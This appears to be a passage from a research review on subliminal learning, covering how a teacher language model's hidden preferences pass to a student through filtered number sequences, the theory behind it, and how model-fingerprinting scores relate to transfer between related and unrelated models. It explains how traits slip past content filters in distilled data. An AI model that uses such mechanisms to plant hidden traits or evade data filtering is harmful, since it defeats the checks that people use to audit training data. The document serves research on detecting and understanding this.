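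A high score is weak evidence that one model descends from another if unrelated models also score highly. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports average scores for unrelated pairs of 0.728 under REEF, 0.751 under AttnDiff and 0.248 under TrFP. At a cut-off of 0.5, REEF rejected none of the unrelated pairs, AttnDiff rejected 28.6% and TrFP rejected all of them.

Part of REEF's problem is statistical. When activations have far more dimensions than there are questions, almost any two of them are close to perpendicular. Both similarity tables are then nearly zero off the diagonal, which makes them look alike. Two sets of random numbers, with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, had a CKA of 0.976. A corrected formula reduced this to 0.001. But unrelated language models still averaged 0.69 with it, compared with 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights, so training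 seems to make models' activations more alike.

REEF reported an average score of only 0.236 for models unrelated to Llama-2-7B. Scores evidently depend on which models and questions are used. In SELF's tests, REEF scores for unrelated models were around 0.2 on one set of questions and around 0.6 on another. AttnDiff likewise found scores below 0.22 for unrelated architectures in one test, but in a larger test with a cut-off of 0.25, 8 of 33 unrelated models were wrongly classified as related.

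### Different scores fade at different distances

The SELF distances in the table come from Zhang and colleagues. All the other figures come from *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, so PCS, ICS and the activation scores share one set of procedures. The last row gives the smallest distance between Llama-2-7B and an unrelated model for SELF, and the average over unrelated pairs for the other scores.

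| Alteration of Llama-2-7B | Amount | PCS | ICS | SELF distance | REEF | AttnDiff | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-1.5 | 370 million tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion tokens, larger vocabulary | 0.93 | 0.46 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
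| Code Llama | 500 billion tokens | 0.53 | 0.02 | 12.7 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Llemma | 700 billion tokens | 0.51 | 0.02 | 12.7 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Sheared-LLaMA, pruned only | cut to 2.7 billion weights | 0.03 | 0.57 | 11.0 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Sheared-LLaMA, retrained | same, plus further pretraining | 0.03 | 0.41 | 9.8 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Sheared-LLaMA, instruction-tuned | same, plus ShareGPT data | 0.03 | 0.40 | 11.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
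| Sheared-LLaMA, pruned only | cut to 1.3 billion weights | 0.02 | 0.45 | 23.3 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Sheared-LLaMA, retrained | same, plus further pretraining | 0.02 | 0.29 | 16.8 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Sheared-LLaMA, instruction-tuned | same, plus ShareGPT data | 0.02 | 0.29 | 16.8 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Unrelated models | none | 0.03 | 0.00 | 34.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

One row looks doubtful. Instruction tuning appears to restore almost all of the 2.7-billion-parameter model's similarity to Llama-2-7B under REEF and TrFP, but the other scores hardly move and the 1.3-billion-parameter model shows no such recovery. A mix-up of files or settings is more likely than a real recovery. The REEF scores for the 1.3-billion-parameter models are also in dispute, because REEF's developers reported scores between 0.94 and 0.97.

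Even without those figures, the scores fade in different orders. Code Llama is just above the cut-off under PCS, but its ICS is barely distinguishable from an unrelated model's. For the pruned model with 2.7 billion weights, PCS has vanished but ICS is above the cut-off. Both models are clear relatives under SELF and TrFP. Saying that two models' similarity "has faded" without naming the score is therefore ambiguous. If hidden trait transfer stops at a particular training distance, these scores cannot all reach their cut-offs there.

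Some features last longer still, including a few that come directly from the weights. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the weights of a single layer to estimate the direction of the unusually large activations that certain tokens produce in Llama-2-7B. That direction barely changed during fine-tuning, while the direction in Llama-3-8B was nearly perpendicular to it. *AWM* (2025), which aligns two models' weights before comparing them, reports correct identification after as many as 5.5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining. In the conference version, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report that all 60 related pairs scored higher than any of the 90 unrelated pairs, though the related pairs' scores may still have fallen a long way.

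Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *SeedPrints* that earlier fingerprints were tested mostly on fine-tuned models, where detection is considerably easier. They look instead for traces of the random initialization. A model with random weights already favours some outputs over others, in a pattern that depends on the random seed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a test that averages a model's outputs over many inputs, picks out those the model favours most, and compares them with another model's. The paper reports that the pattern remains detectable throughout later training. If so, a match would indicate that two models started from the same random weights, even if they had no pretraining in common.

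The less a similarity score falls after further training or pruning, the less it shows how far two related models have drifted apart. Across the six fine-tuned models, TrFP varies by only 0.0006, whereas PCS varies by 0.49. If students learned less from Code Llama's outputs than from Vicuna's, PCS could reflect the difference. By TrFP, both teachers would look almost identical to Llama-2-7B.

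## Why hidden transfer should depend on shared weights

A student that trains on number sequences adjusts the same weights that determine which animal it names as its favourite. If training on the teacher's numbers moves those weights toward the teacher's, the student's preference shifts too. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this training cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's. Their proof requires both models to start from identical weights, and it is the main theoretical reason to expect transfer to fade as weights diverge.

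### The theorem for models with a common start

In the theorem, a teacher and a student start from the same weights θ₀, which can be random or come from a pretrained base model. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent, moving its weights in the direction that most quickly reduces some loss, such as a penalty for not naming owls. The student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) restates the result in terms of the inner product of the two steps, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The inner product is never negative, so the student's step either goes partly in the same direction as the teacher's step or is at right angles to it.

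They also derive the result to first order, which means assuming steps so small that outputs change in proportion to weights. Let J be a table with one row for each output on the training inputs and one column for each weight. Each entry is a gradient, showing how fast that output changes as that weight increases. The teacher's step Δ_T changes its outputs by about JΔ_T. The student still produces the original outputs, so JΔ_T is also its error. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is η, the student's step is

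Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

and its inner product with the teacher's step is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η Δ_TᵀJᵀJΔ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖²

A squared length cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's step leaves every training output unchanged to first order.

For models that output probabilities, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives the corresponding matrix as JᵀHJ, where H = diag(p) − ppᵀ and p is the list of probabilities. This matrix cannot reverse the direction either. Training on sampled text replaces the probabilities with single draws, which makes the step noisier without changing its average, as long as the samples are unfiltered.

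The result carries over to the trait because the teacher's step was −ε∇L, where L is the teacher's own loss and ε its learning rate. The student's step therefore changes L by

∇L · Δ_S = −(1/ε) Δ_T · Δ_S ≤ 0

The student gets better at naming owls, or at least no worse, although its training data never mention them.

Real experiments don't meet these conditions exactly. Teachers and students take many steps, and the gradients change along the way. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step separately, can also break the guarantee, although Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that language-model students needed such an optimizer to pick up the trait. When a system prompt supplies the trait, the teacher's weights don't change, so Δ_T is zero. The theorem then applies only indirectly, if some small change in weights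 would have altered the outputs in the same way as the prompt.

### When the two models start from different weights

The same first-order argument can be extended to a teacher that starts from θ₀ and a student that starts from different weights φ₀. What follows is a derivation, not a published theorem. Let J_T and J_S be the two models' gradients on the training inputs, each calculated at that model's own starting point. The models may disagree on those inputs even before the teacher acquires the trait. Call this gap g, the teacher's original outputs minus the student's. The student's error is now J_TΔ_T + g, so

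Δ_S = η J_Sᵀ(J_TΔ_T + g)

When the student and teacher start from different weights, the student's gradients, J_S, replace one of the two Js, and the product becomes J_SᵀJ_T. This product can move the student in any direction, so the guarantee that the student won't move away from the teacher no longer holds.

Now let b_S be the gradient of the student's trait, for example of the log-probability that it names the owl. The trait changes by b_S · Δ_S. A control student, trained on the same teacher's outputs from before it had the trait, takes the step ηJ_Sᵀg. Subtracting its change from the student's removes the gap:

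control-adjusted transfer ≈ η (J_S b_S) · (J_TΔ_T)

The first list, J_S b_S, shows how the student's outputs on the training inputs would change if something pushed the student towards the trait. The second, J_TΔ_T, shows how the teacher's outputs on the same inputs changed when it acquired the trait. Transfer is positive when the two lists agree. For example, a teacher might write more sevens after coming to prefer owls. Training a student on that teacher's numbers will then make the student prefer owls if a push towards preferring owls would also make the student write more sevens.

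The distance between θ₀ and φ₀ does not appear in this formula. Reordering the student's hidden units with a permutation P turns J_S into J_S P and b_S into Pᵀb_S, which leaves the product J_S b_S unchanged. Identical starting weights make the lists agree because both come from the same gradients, and similar weights make agreement likely. But weights can diverge without changing the lists, and a small change to particular weights can disrupt them. The formula also holds only near the start of training. When the gap between the models is large, the student spends most of its training learning general differences between them, and its gradients will have changed by the end.

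### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights and increasing the first strengthens the trait, so the trait direction is (1, 0). The teacher moves 0.1 in this direction. The gradient of the teacher's output on the only training input is (0.6, 0.8), so the output rises by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. If the gap g is zero, the student's error is also 0.06.

A student with the same gradient takes the step

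η × 0.06 × (0.6, 0.8) = η(0.036, 0.048)

and moves +0.036η along the trait direction. A student with gradient (−0.8, 0.6) takes the step η(−0.048, 0.036) and moves −0.048η, away from the trait. Both gradients have length 1, so both students reduce their error at the same rate. Someone who watched only the training loss could not tell them apart.

Suppose the models also have a third weight that affects neither the trait nor the training output. Its gradients are zero, so the first student still moves 0.036η along the trait direction, whatever the third weight's value. If the teacher starts at (1, 1, 0) and the student at (1, 1, 10), their cosine similarity is 0.14 and their relative distance is 7.1, yet transfer is exactly as strong as between models with identical starting weights.

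Cosine similarity can also be misleadingly high. If the third weight is 100 in both models, the similarity stays above 0.999 even when the first two weights are both 1 in one model and both −1 in the other. In a non-linear model, that difference could change the gradient from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6).

### MNIST networks with a common start

Cloud and colleagues tested the theory on a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits, and its auxiliary outputs change only because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts with the same random weights as the teacher did and learns to match only the auxiliary outputs, on images of random noise. It can then classify real digits much better than the 10% expected by chance.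 The trait in this experiment is an ability rather than a preference, so it is easy to measure.

The theorem covers one step, so Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed students throughout training. With three auxiliary outputs and 100 random seeds, students reached an average accuracy of 55%, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's imitation gradient with the gradient that would have taught it digits directly. The two agreed on about 78% of steps, but only weakly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed the part of each step that agreed with the digit gradient, accuracy fell to 10%, although the students matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. When they only weakened the agreement early in training, accuracy was 49%. In this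 network, the effect the theorem describes seems to cause most of the transfer, even though it is tiny at any one step.

Madl used the theorem to predict how much transfer would occur. His predictor, coverage, is the cosine between the student's first step and the teacher's total change in weights. Across 54 kinds of noise image, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the student's final accuracy. The size of the student's first step predicted accuracy poorly, with a correlation of −0.36. For noise that contained only fine detail, coverage predicted an accuracy of 81.5% and the student reached 82.5%, although this noise seemed unlikely to teach anything about digits and Madl had listed it in advance as a case of low transfer.

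In another test, Madl mixed two kinds of noise in varying proportions. Coverage rose from 0.012 to 0.042, and accuracy on the digits rose from 12%, which is almost no transfer, to 54%. The choice of noise does not affect the teacher's weights or the student's starting weights, so every weight-similarity score stays constant. Coverage changes because it takes the training inputs into account. However, its theoretical basis weakens as the teacher trains for longer. The cosine between the student's actual first step and the step given by the first-order formula fell from 0.98 to 0.87 as the teacher moved further from its starting point.

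When the teacher and student started from different random weights, Madl calculated an overlap at or below zero in every case. The students performed at chance, as expected.

### The kernel account

A kernel, in this context, measures how much a weight change that alters a network's response to one input also alters its response to another. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, worked out the theorem in these terms for the MNIST network. Let W_z be the output layer for digits, W_h the auxiliary output layer, and K the kernel that relates the last hidden layer's activations on a digit image to its activations on a noise image. With a common start and one teacher step, the student's digit outputs change by about

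Δz = −ηη_T MMᵀ∇ℓ, where M = W_zKW_hᵀ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit outputs, and η_T is the teacher's learning rate. Like JᵀJ, MMᵀ can shrink what the teacher learned or remove parts of it, but cannot reverse it.

Splitting M into three factors also shows what can limit transfer. The rank of M, the number of independent directions it can pass on, is at most the number of auxiliary outputs. In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose steeply between one and ten auxiliary outputs and then levelled off. The kernel K depends on the training inputs, and training on random noise produced more transfer than training on real digit images.

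Over many steps, two further terms appear, one from the drift of the gradients and one from the teacher's other training examples. Li and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that both are noise that averages out. Their measurements fit this assumption, since the student's steps were erratic but on average moved it towards the correct digits.

Li and colleagues' students reached 75.2% accuracy when they shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when they didn't, close to the 8.4% of an untrained student. Li and colleagues conclude that a common start is strictly necessary, but their formula supports a weaker claim. With different starts, the product becomes M_SM_Tᵀ, with one factor from each model, and it may still favour the teacher's direction if the two factors are similar. The kernel account therefore predicts that transfer fades gradually as two models drift apart, at a rate that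 depends on the training inputs, and it gives no distance at which transfer must stop.

Li and colleagues also varied the inputs for a language model. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a hidden preference for cats and trained students from the same base model on its outputs. The students chose cats in 91% of answers after training on number sequences, 63% after training on random gibberish and 34% after training on answers to medical questions, compared with 3% without the preference. As in the MNIST test, the weights were equally similar in all three cases.

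### Compatible output layers

A new random seed changes a network's hidden and output layers together, so the failures across seeds do not show which of them has to match. Brockers and colleagues changed them separately in an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 units. New random weights in either or both of the student's hidden layers reduced transfer, but transfer returned with enough auxiliary outputs. New weights in the auxiliary output layer strongly suppressed transfer. With a new digit output layer, accuracy stayed at chance regardless of the number of auxiliary outputs.

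Transfer also occurred when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network, a different architecture used for images. In all these cases the two models shared only their output layers. Brockers and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues had obtained transfer between architectures only by first training the student to imitate the teacher.

Brockers and colleagues explain the result in two stages. The auxiliary outputs are fixed combinations of the last hidden layer's activations, so to match them the student has to reproduce part of the teacher's activations, whatever hidden weights it starts with. The student's digit layer, which doesn't change during this training, can then convert those activations into the correct digits only if it resembles the teacher's digit layer. The kernel formula is also consistent with this explanation. Kernels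 in very wide random networks tend towards the same values whatever the starting weights, so two students can have dissimilar hidden weights but similar factors M.

They also disturbed the student's auxiliary layer with random noise. Let r be the size of the noise divided by the size of the layer. For small r, they derive an upper limit on the average cosine between the student's and teacher's early weight changes, namely the original cosine multiplied by

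1/√(1 + r²)

This r is the relative Frobenius distance between the two models' auxiliary layers, and the multiplier is the layers' cosine similarity when the change is perpendicular. So a weight-similarity score can track the fading of the transfer signal in this network if it covers only the auxiliary layer. The measured decline matched the formula well in the first hidden layer but was faster than predicted in the second.

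Starting from the same weights did not guarantee transfer either. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, the output layers drifted during training and the student's accuracy collapsed, even though the teacher still classified digits well.

This account is harder to apply to language models because they have no separate auxiliary layer, only a single output matrix with one row for each token. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the rows for numbers might act as the auxiliary layer and the rows for animals as the digit layer, but they tested only image classifiers.

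Madl's language-model experiments give some support to the idea that output rows matter. He trained a teacher to favour one token, such as "seven", and removed that token from the student's loss. The student learned to favour it anyway. The teacher had also raised the probabilities of "eight", "nine" and "six", whose output rows point in similar directions, and learning to raise these also raised the student's probability of "seven". When Madl made the row for "seven" perpendicular to those of its neighbours, the student's probability of "seven" fell by a factor of more than 500. Separately pretrained models develop similar neighbourhoods of tokens, and the preference passed even to an independently pretrained model. However, this training data still includes related words, so it has more to do with the trait than number sequences have to do with owls.

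If transfer depends on the output layers, two language models could drift far apart in their hidden layers and still pass traits to each other. PCS, which covers all the weights, would then fall before transfer stopped. A developer who replaced the output layer might also stop transfer while leaving the SELF distance at zero, since SELF uses only attention weights.

### Decisive tokens and early layers

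An owl-loving teacher writes mostly the same numbers as a teacher with a different favourite animal would have written. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) looked for the exceptions, which they call divergence tokens. Blank and colleagues describe these as the positions where teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens. About 5% of tokens carry most of the signal, according to the summary by Brockers and colleagues.

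In the overlap formula, each training output adds one product to the total. The teacher's entry is close to zero for most positions, and the large products come from the divergence tokens. This is compatible with the kernel account and adds that a few terms may account for most of the total.

Schrodi and colleagues also challenge the idea that number tokens pass on animal preferences because their output rows happen to be linked. Blank and colleagues report that transfer persisted when students trained only on tokens without such links. Madl accepts that divergence tokens may account for most of the effect for preferences in number sequences. His output-row mechanism therefore probably explains a different kind of transfer from the one in the owl experiment.

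On this account, whether transfer survives as two models drift apart depends on whether the student still responds to the decisive tokens as the teacher's base model would have. Because there are few such tokens, transfer could vary widely between traits and datasets at the same weight distance, and it might stop abruptly. Schrodi and colleagues also trace the signal to the early layers, so changes there should weaken transfer most. SELF covers those layers, unlike ICS as the TrFP paper computed it. But SELF's developers designed it to survive further training, so the SELF distance may stay low after transfer has stopped.

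### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour towards some trait when added to its activations. Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts on a teacher largely as a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations. They found the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between its activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral one, and the student's by comparing its activations before and after training.

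The student's vector became steadily more similar to the teacher's during training, while the vectors of control students had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the teacher's. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, with the prompt still in place, prevented nearly all transfer. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the trait. These interventions are stronger evidence than the similarity because they show that the vectors contribute to the transfer.

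This account also helps with the system-prompt problem in the theorem. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations has the same effect as changing the layer's bias, a weight added to its output regardless of the input. A prompt that works like a steering vector therefore works like a small change in weights, which could take the place of Δ_T.

Models from different developers can represent owls equally well, so Blank and colleagues need another reason why the trait does not pass between them. They propose that a vector for owls makes a model talk about owls, which works much the same way in any model, and also shifts unrelated outputs such as numbers in a way specific to that model. To test this, they steered a model with its own vector for a trait and measured whether it became better at predicting text from a teacher with that trait. With ten traits and two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct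 and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, steering helped reliably when the same model had written the text. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Between two versions of OLMo-3-7B, Instruct and Think, steering helped in every setting.

This test comes close to measuring the overlap in the formula above. Without training a student, it compares how steering towards the trait changes one model's numbers with how the trait changed the other's. It is still indirect, because a better prediction under steering does not prove that training would install the trait. If the steering-vector account is right, transfer should persist between related models as long as their vectors have the same side effects on numbers, and disappear once those side effects differ, even if both models represent owls accurately.

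The account fits the MNIST experiments less well. There the student learns to distinguish ten digits, and adding the same vector to its activations for every image could hardly produce that ability.

### Accidental structure in the weights

If the side effects specific to each model come from chance features of its weights, they have no meaning that a different model could share. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that a teacher behaves almost like a random network when it turns a preference into numbers. A teacher that loves lions and one that loves tigers may write dissimilar numbers, even though the animals are alike. A student can recover the right animal from the numbers only if it has the same chance connections as the teacher. On this view, transfer is fragile because similar datasets do not lead back to similar traits, so shuffling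 the numbers or paraphrasing the text can destroy the signal.

Hadley and Gultepe's main evidence is that adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights strengthened transfer. They acknowledge that this does not prove accidental structure is the only cause. Noise can also change other things, such as how strongly a given prompt affects the outputs.

Hadley and Gultepe's results also conflict with part of the steering-vector account. They trained students on numbers from teachers given a preference by either a steering vector or a system prompt. Students of the steered teachers learned to add the teacher's vector. Students of the prompted teachers acquired the preference at least as strongly, but their activations did not match their teacher's vector. The disagreement may come partly from how the two teams define the vector. Hadley and Gultepe calculated it from requests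 such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues used the system prompt itself, and a student could match the second vector without matching the first. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers, which a difference in definition does not explain. Blank and colleagues ran the interventions described above on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, while Hadley and Gultepe used Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the steering-vector account may hold only for some models.

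On the accidental-structure account, hidden transfer between models that drift apart depends on whether further training preserves connections that serve no purpose. Nothing in training favors keeping them, so they should weaken as the weights change, perhaps long before the models lose any shared knowledge. Transfer would then decline along with a score such as PCS, which responds to every change in the weights. TrFP and REEF, on which Code Llama scored nearly 1, would predict its loss poorly.

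### What the accounts imply for Code Llama

Suppose a teacher based on Code Llama writes number sequences for a student based on Llama-2-7B. If transfer depends on accidental connections, little of the trait should transfer, because Code Llama's weights changed by about 1.6 times their original size, which probably diluted or overwrote many of those connections. Transfer also seems unlikely if it depends on decisive tokens and early layers, because Code Llama's query weights changed much more in the first eight layers than those of Llama 2's chat version did.

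Transfer is more likely under the output-layer account, because Code Llama inherited its output matrix from Llama 2, and training on programs may have left the rows for numbers and animals nearly unchanged. Under the kernel and steering-vector accounts, the weights alone are not enough to predict transfer, but Blank and colleagues' prediction test could be used instead. This would involve steering Llama 2 towards owls and checking whether it became better at predicting the Code Llama teacher's numbers. The test might still not predict the outcome for a particular student, because Nief and colleagues found that minor changes to the prompt context can dramatically alter the amount of transfer in open models.

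To separate the output-layer account from the others, a researcher could make two versions of the Code Llama teacher, one with its own output matrix and one with Llama 2's, and train a Llama 2 student on the numbers each generates. If only the second version passed on the trait, the output matrix would be the likely barrier, even though swapping it would leave most of the weights, and therefore the PCS, almost unchanged.

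## Transfer between models that share only part of their training

Experiments on small models found weak hidden trait transfer even between models that had never shared any weights. The first cross-model experiments, which used much larger models, had suggested that transfer stops when the base models differ. If it did, a developer would need to know only whether two models were related, not how similar their weights were.

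### Early tests between different models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5, but found it between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they say came from the same checkpoint. OpenAI keeps the weights of both models private, so outsiders cannot measure how similar they are. The transfer between them is consistent with the idea that models must share a starting checkpoint, but it does not show how much further training the models can undergo before transfer stops.

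Blank and colleagues ran the cross-model test in both directions with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. A system prompt gave each teacher a preference for cats, dogs or tigers. A student based on the other model was then trained on the teacher's filtered numbers. The table shows how often the students named the teacher's animal, with 5,000 answers for each trained student.

| Animal | Qwen student, OLMo teacher | OLMo student, Qwen teacher |
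|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% before training, 1.2% after | 1.5% before, 1.7% after |
| Dog | 10.1% before, 5.2% after | 11.9% before, 13.2% after |
| Tiger | 8.4% before, 2.6% after | 11.3% before, 6.2% after |

Blank and colleagues conclude that transfer does not occur between these models, but they compare each student with the same model before training, not with a control student trained on trait-free numbers. Numbers from a tiger-loving teacher are unlikely to make a student name tigers less often, so the fall from 8.4% to 2.6% probably comes from training on numbers of any kind. The comparison therefore rules out a large effect but could miss one of a point or two. For example, if a control student had fallen to 1%, the teacher's preference would have added 1.6 percentage points.

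Same-model transfer was far larger. With Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student, cat answers rose from 2.0% to an average of 67.7% over six random seeds. Blank and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion weights on the same teacher's numbers. These students' cat answers changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Each size was pretrained separately, and belonging to the same family was evidently not enough for transfer.

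### Separating initialization from data order

Tang and colleagues studied which shared parts of training matter for transfer. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights, and variants that share only its random starting weights, only the order of its pretraining text, or neither.

These are base models with no instruction tuning, so they complete text instead of answering questions. Tang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each teacher to complete 50 sentence openings, such as "My favorite animal is the", with its animal. The teacher then continued lists of random three-digit numbers, and each student trained on 10,000 filtered completions. The researchers then averaged the probability that the student gave the animal's name after 50 different openings. This can reveal changes that a sample of answers would miss.

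Each student's matched control trained on numbers from the teacher's base model before it acquired the preference.

An average over thousands of runs could obscure a few strong successes, so Tang and colleagues compared individual students with the highest-scoring control. For each animal and pairing of base models, they found the highest probability that any control gave the target animal across at least 30 training settings, then counted how many of the teachers' students exceeded it.

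Even if the teacher's preference had no effect, a student with 30 comparable controls would beat them all by luck about once in 31 tries. To estimate how many students could beat every control by luck, the researchers randomly reassigned the control label among runs with the same pairing and settings, then recounted, 20,000 times. When the models differed in both initialization and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students beat every control, compared with 586 or fewer in 95% of the shuffled counts.

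The table gives results from Tang and colleagues for hard-label distillation. Gains are in percentage points over the matched control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same random initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
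| Different initialization and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same random initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Different initialization and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Across sizes and architectures** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
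| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The medians leave out every student that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate what a typical student gained.

In Pythia, most of the transfer is lost when the two models differ only in data order, even though they share the same random initialization and train on the same text. Tang and colleagues also compared average gains over all students, with training settings matched. Students with the same base model as the teacher gained 32 points more than students whose base model differed only in data order. The students that differed only in data order gained 2.6 points more than students that shared the data order but not the initialization, and 2.2 points more than students that shared neither.

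A shared random initialization therefore helps in Pythia, but it accounts for only a small part of the same-model advantage. This is compatible with Cloud and colleagues' theorem, which requires the teacher and student to have identical weights when the teacher begins to acquire the trait. Here the teacher begins to acquire it after 143,000 steps of pretraining, and by then different data orders have given the models different weights.

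The pooled Pythia figures exaggerate how much a shared initialization matters, because the mix of animals differs between conditions. Preferences for dogs pass between models more strongly than those for cats, lions or pigs, and dog runs make up 55% of the total when only the data order differs but 25% when initialization differs too. For dogs alone, the median gain falls by roughly half, from 10.4 to 5.6 points, whereas the pooled median falls from 6.0 to 0.8. Sharing the data order without the initialization had no detectable benefit for dogs, and for lions the number of students above every control was not clearly higher than expected by chance.

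The small cross-model gains seem specific to the teacher's animal. Dog-favoring teachers based on other models raised Pythia-160M's probability of "dog" by 4.2 points, but no other tested animal's probability rose by more than 0.1 points.

One flaw in the controls is that the control students trained on much longer lists of numbers. Fine-tuning taught the teachers to stop after a single word, and many also stopped early when writing numbers. The median dog teacher wrote an average of 1.9 numbers per list, while the original model wrote 12.8 before reaching the length limit. Short lists seem unlikely to favour whichever animal the teacher preferred, but the cross-model check covered only dogs, which were among the two most likely animals in these models from the start. A better control would be a student trained by another model's lion-loving teacher. That student should not become more likely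 to name dogs.

### Different corpora, sizes and architectures

To test the effect of a different corpus, Tang and colleagues used OLMo models with about a billion weights. The models' developers had pretrained them on three text collections, Dolma 1.7, DCLM-baseline and C4. The teachers preferred elephants, to which the untrained students already gave a probability of 2.3% to 3.5%.

Same-model students again gained the most, averaging 8 to 9 points more than students of a different model. When the corpus differed, a shared random initialization gave no detectable advantage. Students that had it gained about 0.3 points less than students that did not, which is not a statistically significant difference. With only six pairings in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have detected one as large as the 6.8-point matching advantage for dogs in Pythia.

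The difference may arise because training on different text separates two models more than training on the same text in a different order. Tang and colleagues did not run the number-sequence experiment on Pythia models trained on different text, so the comparison is between two families that also differ in size and in the animals tested.

In the OLMo experiment, a pair of models with the same random initialization showed no more transfer than a pair with different initializations. A developer might correctly identify the shared initialization with a fingerprinting method such as SeedPrints, but this result limits what the developer can infer from it about transfer.

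Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M differ in the number and width of their layers, so they cannot have the same starting weights, yet 18% of students beat every control. Between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, 14% of students did. Those two models differ in architecture, size and corpus, though their tokenizers are similar.

The effect extends beyond animal preferences. Tang and colleagues repeated several cross-model tests with six preferences for trees and colours. Transfer was significant in each condition when they pooled the six, although some individual preferences, such as pine or maple, failed in some tests.

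A signal that passes between architectures cannot depend entirely on accidental features of one model's weights. The signal may simply be how often the teacher writes each number. Tang and colleagues recorded the frequencies of the first numbers in a teacher's lists, then filled new lists with random numbers drawn at those frequencies. This removed any information in the order of the numbers and any connection with the prompt. The artificial lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia-160M and two of its variants, and 5% to 36% in four OLMo-1B models.

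If a preference for dogs makes the same numbers more likely in many models, the frequencies of those numbers could carry the preference to an unrelated student. This is a guess, because the experiment used teachers and students based on the same model. This explanation may also apply mainly to small base models. In larger instruction-tuned models, Cloud and colleagues and Schrodi and colleagues found that shuffling numbers across a teacher's answers removed most of the transfer.

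### Soft labels and the animal's own name

Tang and colleagues found no consistent same-model advantage with soft-label distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. The teachers acquired their preferences from about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned the animal's popularity in passing. Control students learned from a placebo teacher trained on similar documents without animals. This placebo matched the teachers with preferences more closely than the control teacher did in the number experiments, where the control had no fine-tuning.

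Tang and colleagues tested whether preferences for bears and lions transfer in all 100 ordered pairings of ten Pythia-160M models, and tested four other animals in a smaller set of pairings. Every student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than its control did. The bear preference also transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of models of different sizes or families, including Qwen2.5-0.5B with Qwen3-0.6B. In 13 of the 30, the student's preference for bears increased more than it did with a teacher built from the student's own base model.

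This is weaker evidence of hidden transfer than it appears. A filter excludes text that names an animal, but the teacher's probabilities still cover every token, including "bear". A student can therefore learn the preference openly by copying the teacher's higher probability for that word.

To measure how much this matters, Tang and colleagues used a version of the method that keeps only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, and removed 43 tokens for animal names from the calculation. The removal sharply reduced transfer from a Pythia-160M teacher to a Pythia-160M student and almost eliminated transfer to a Pythia-410M student.

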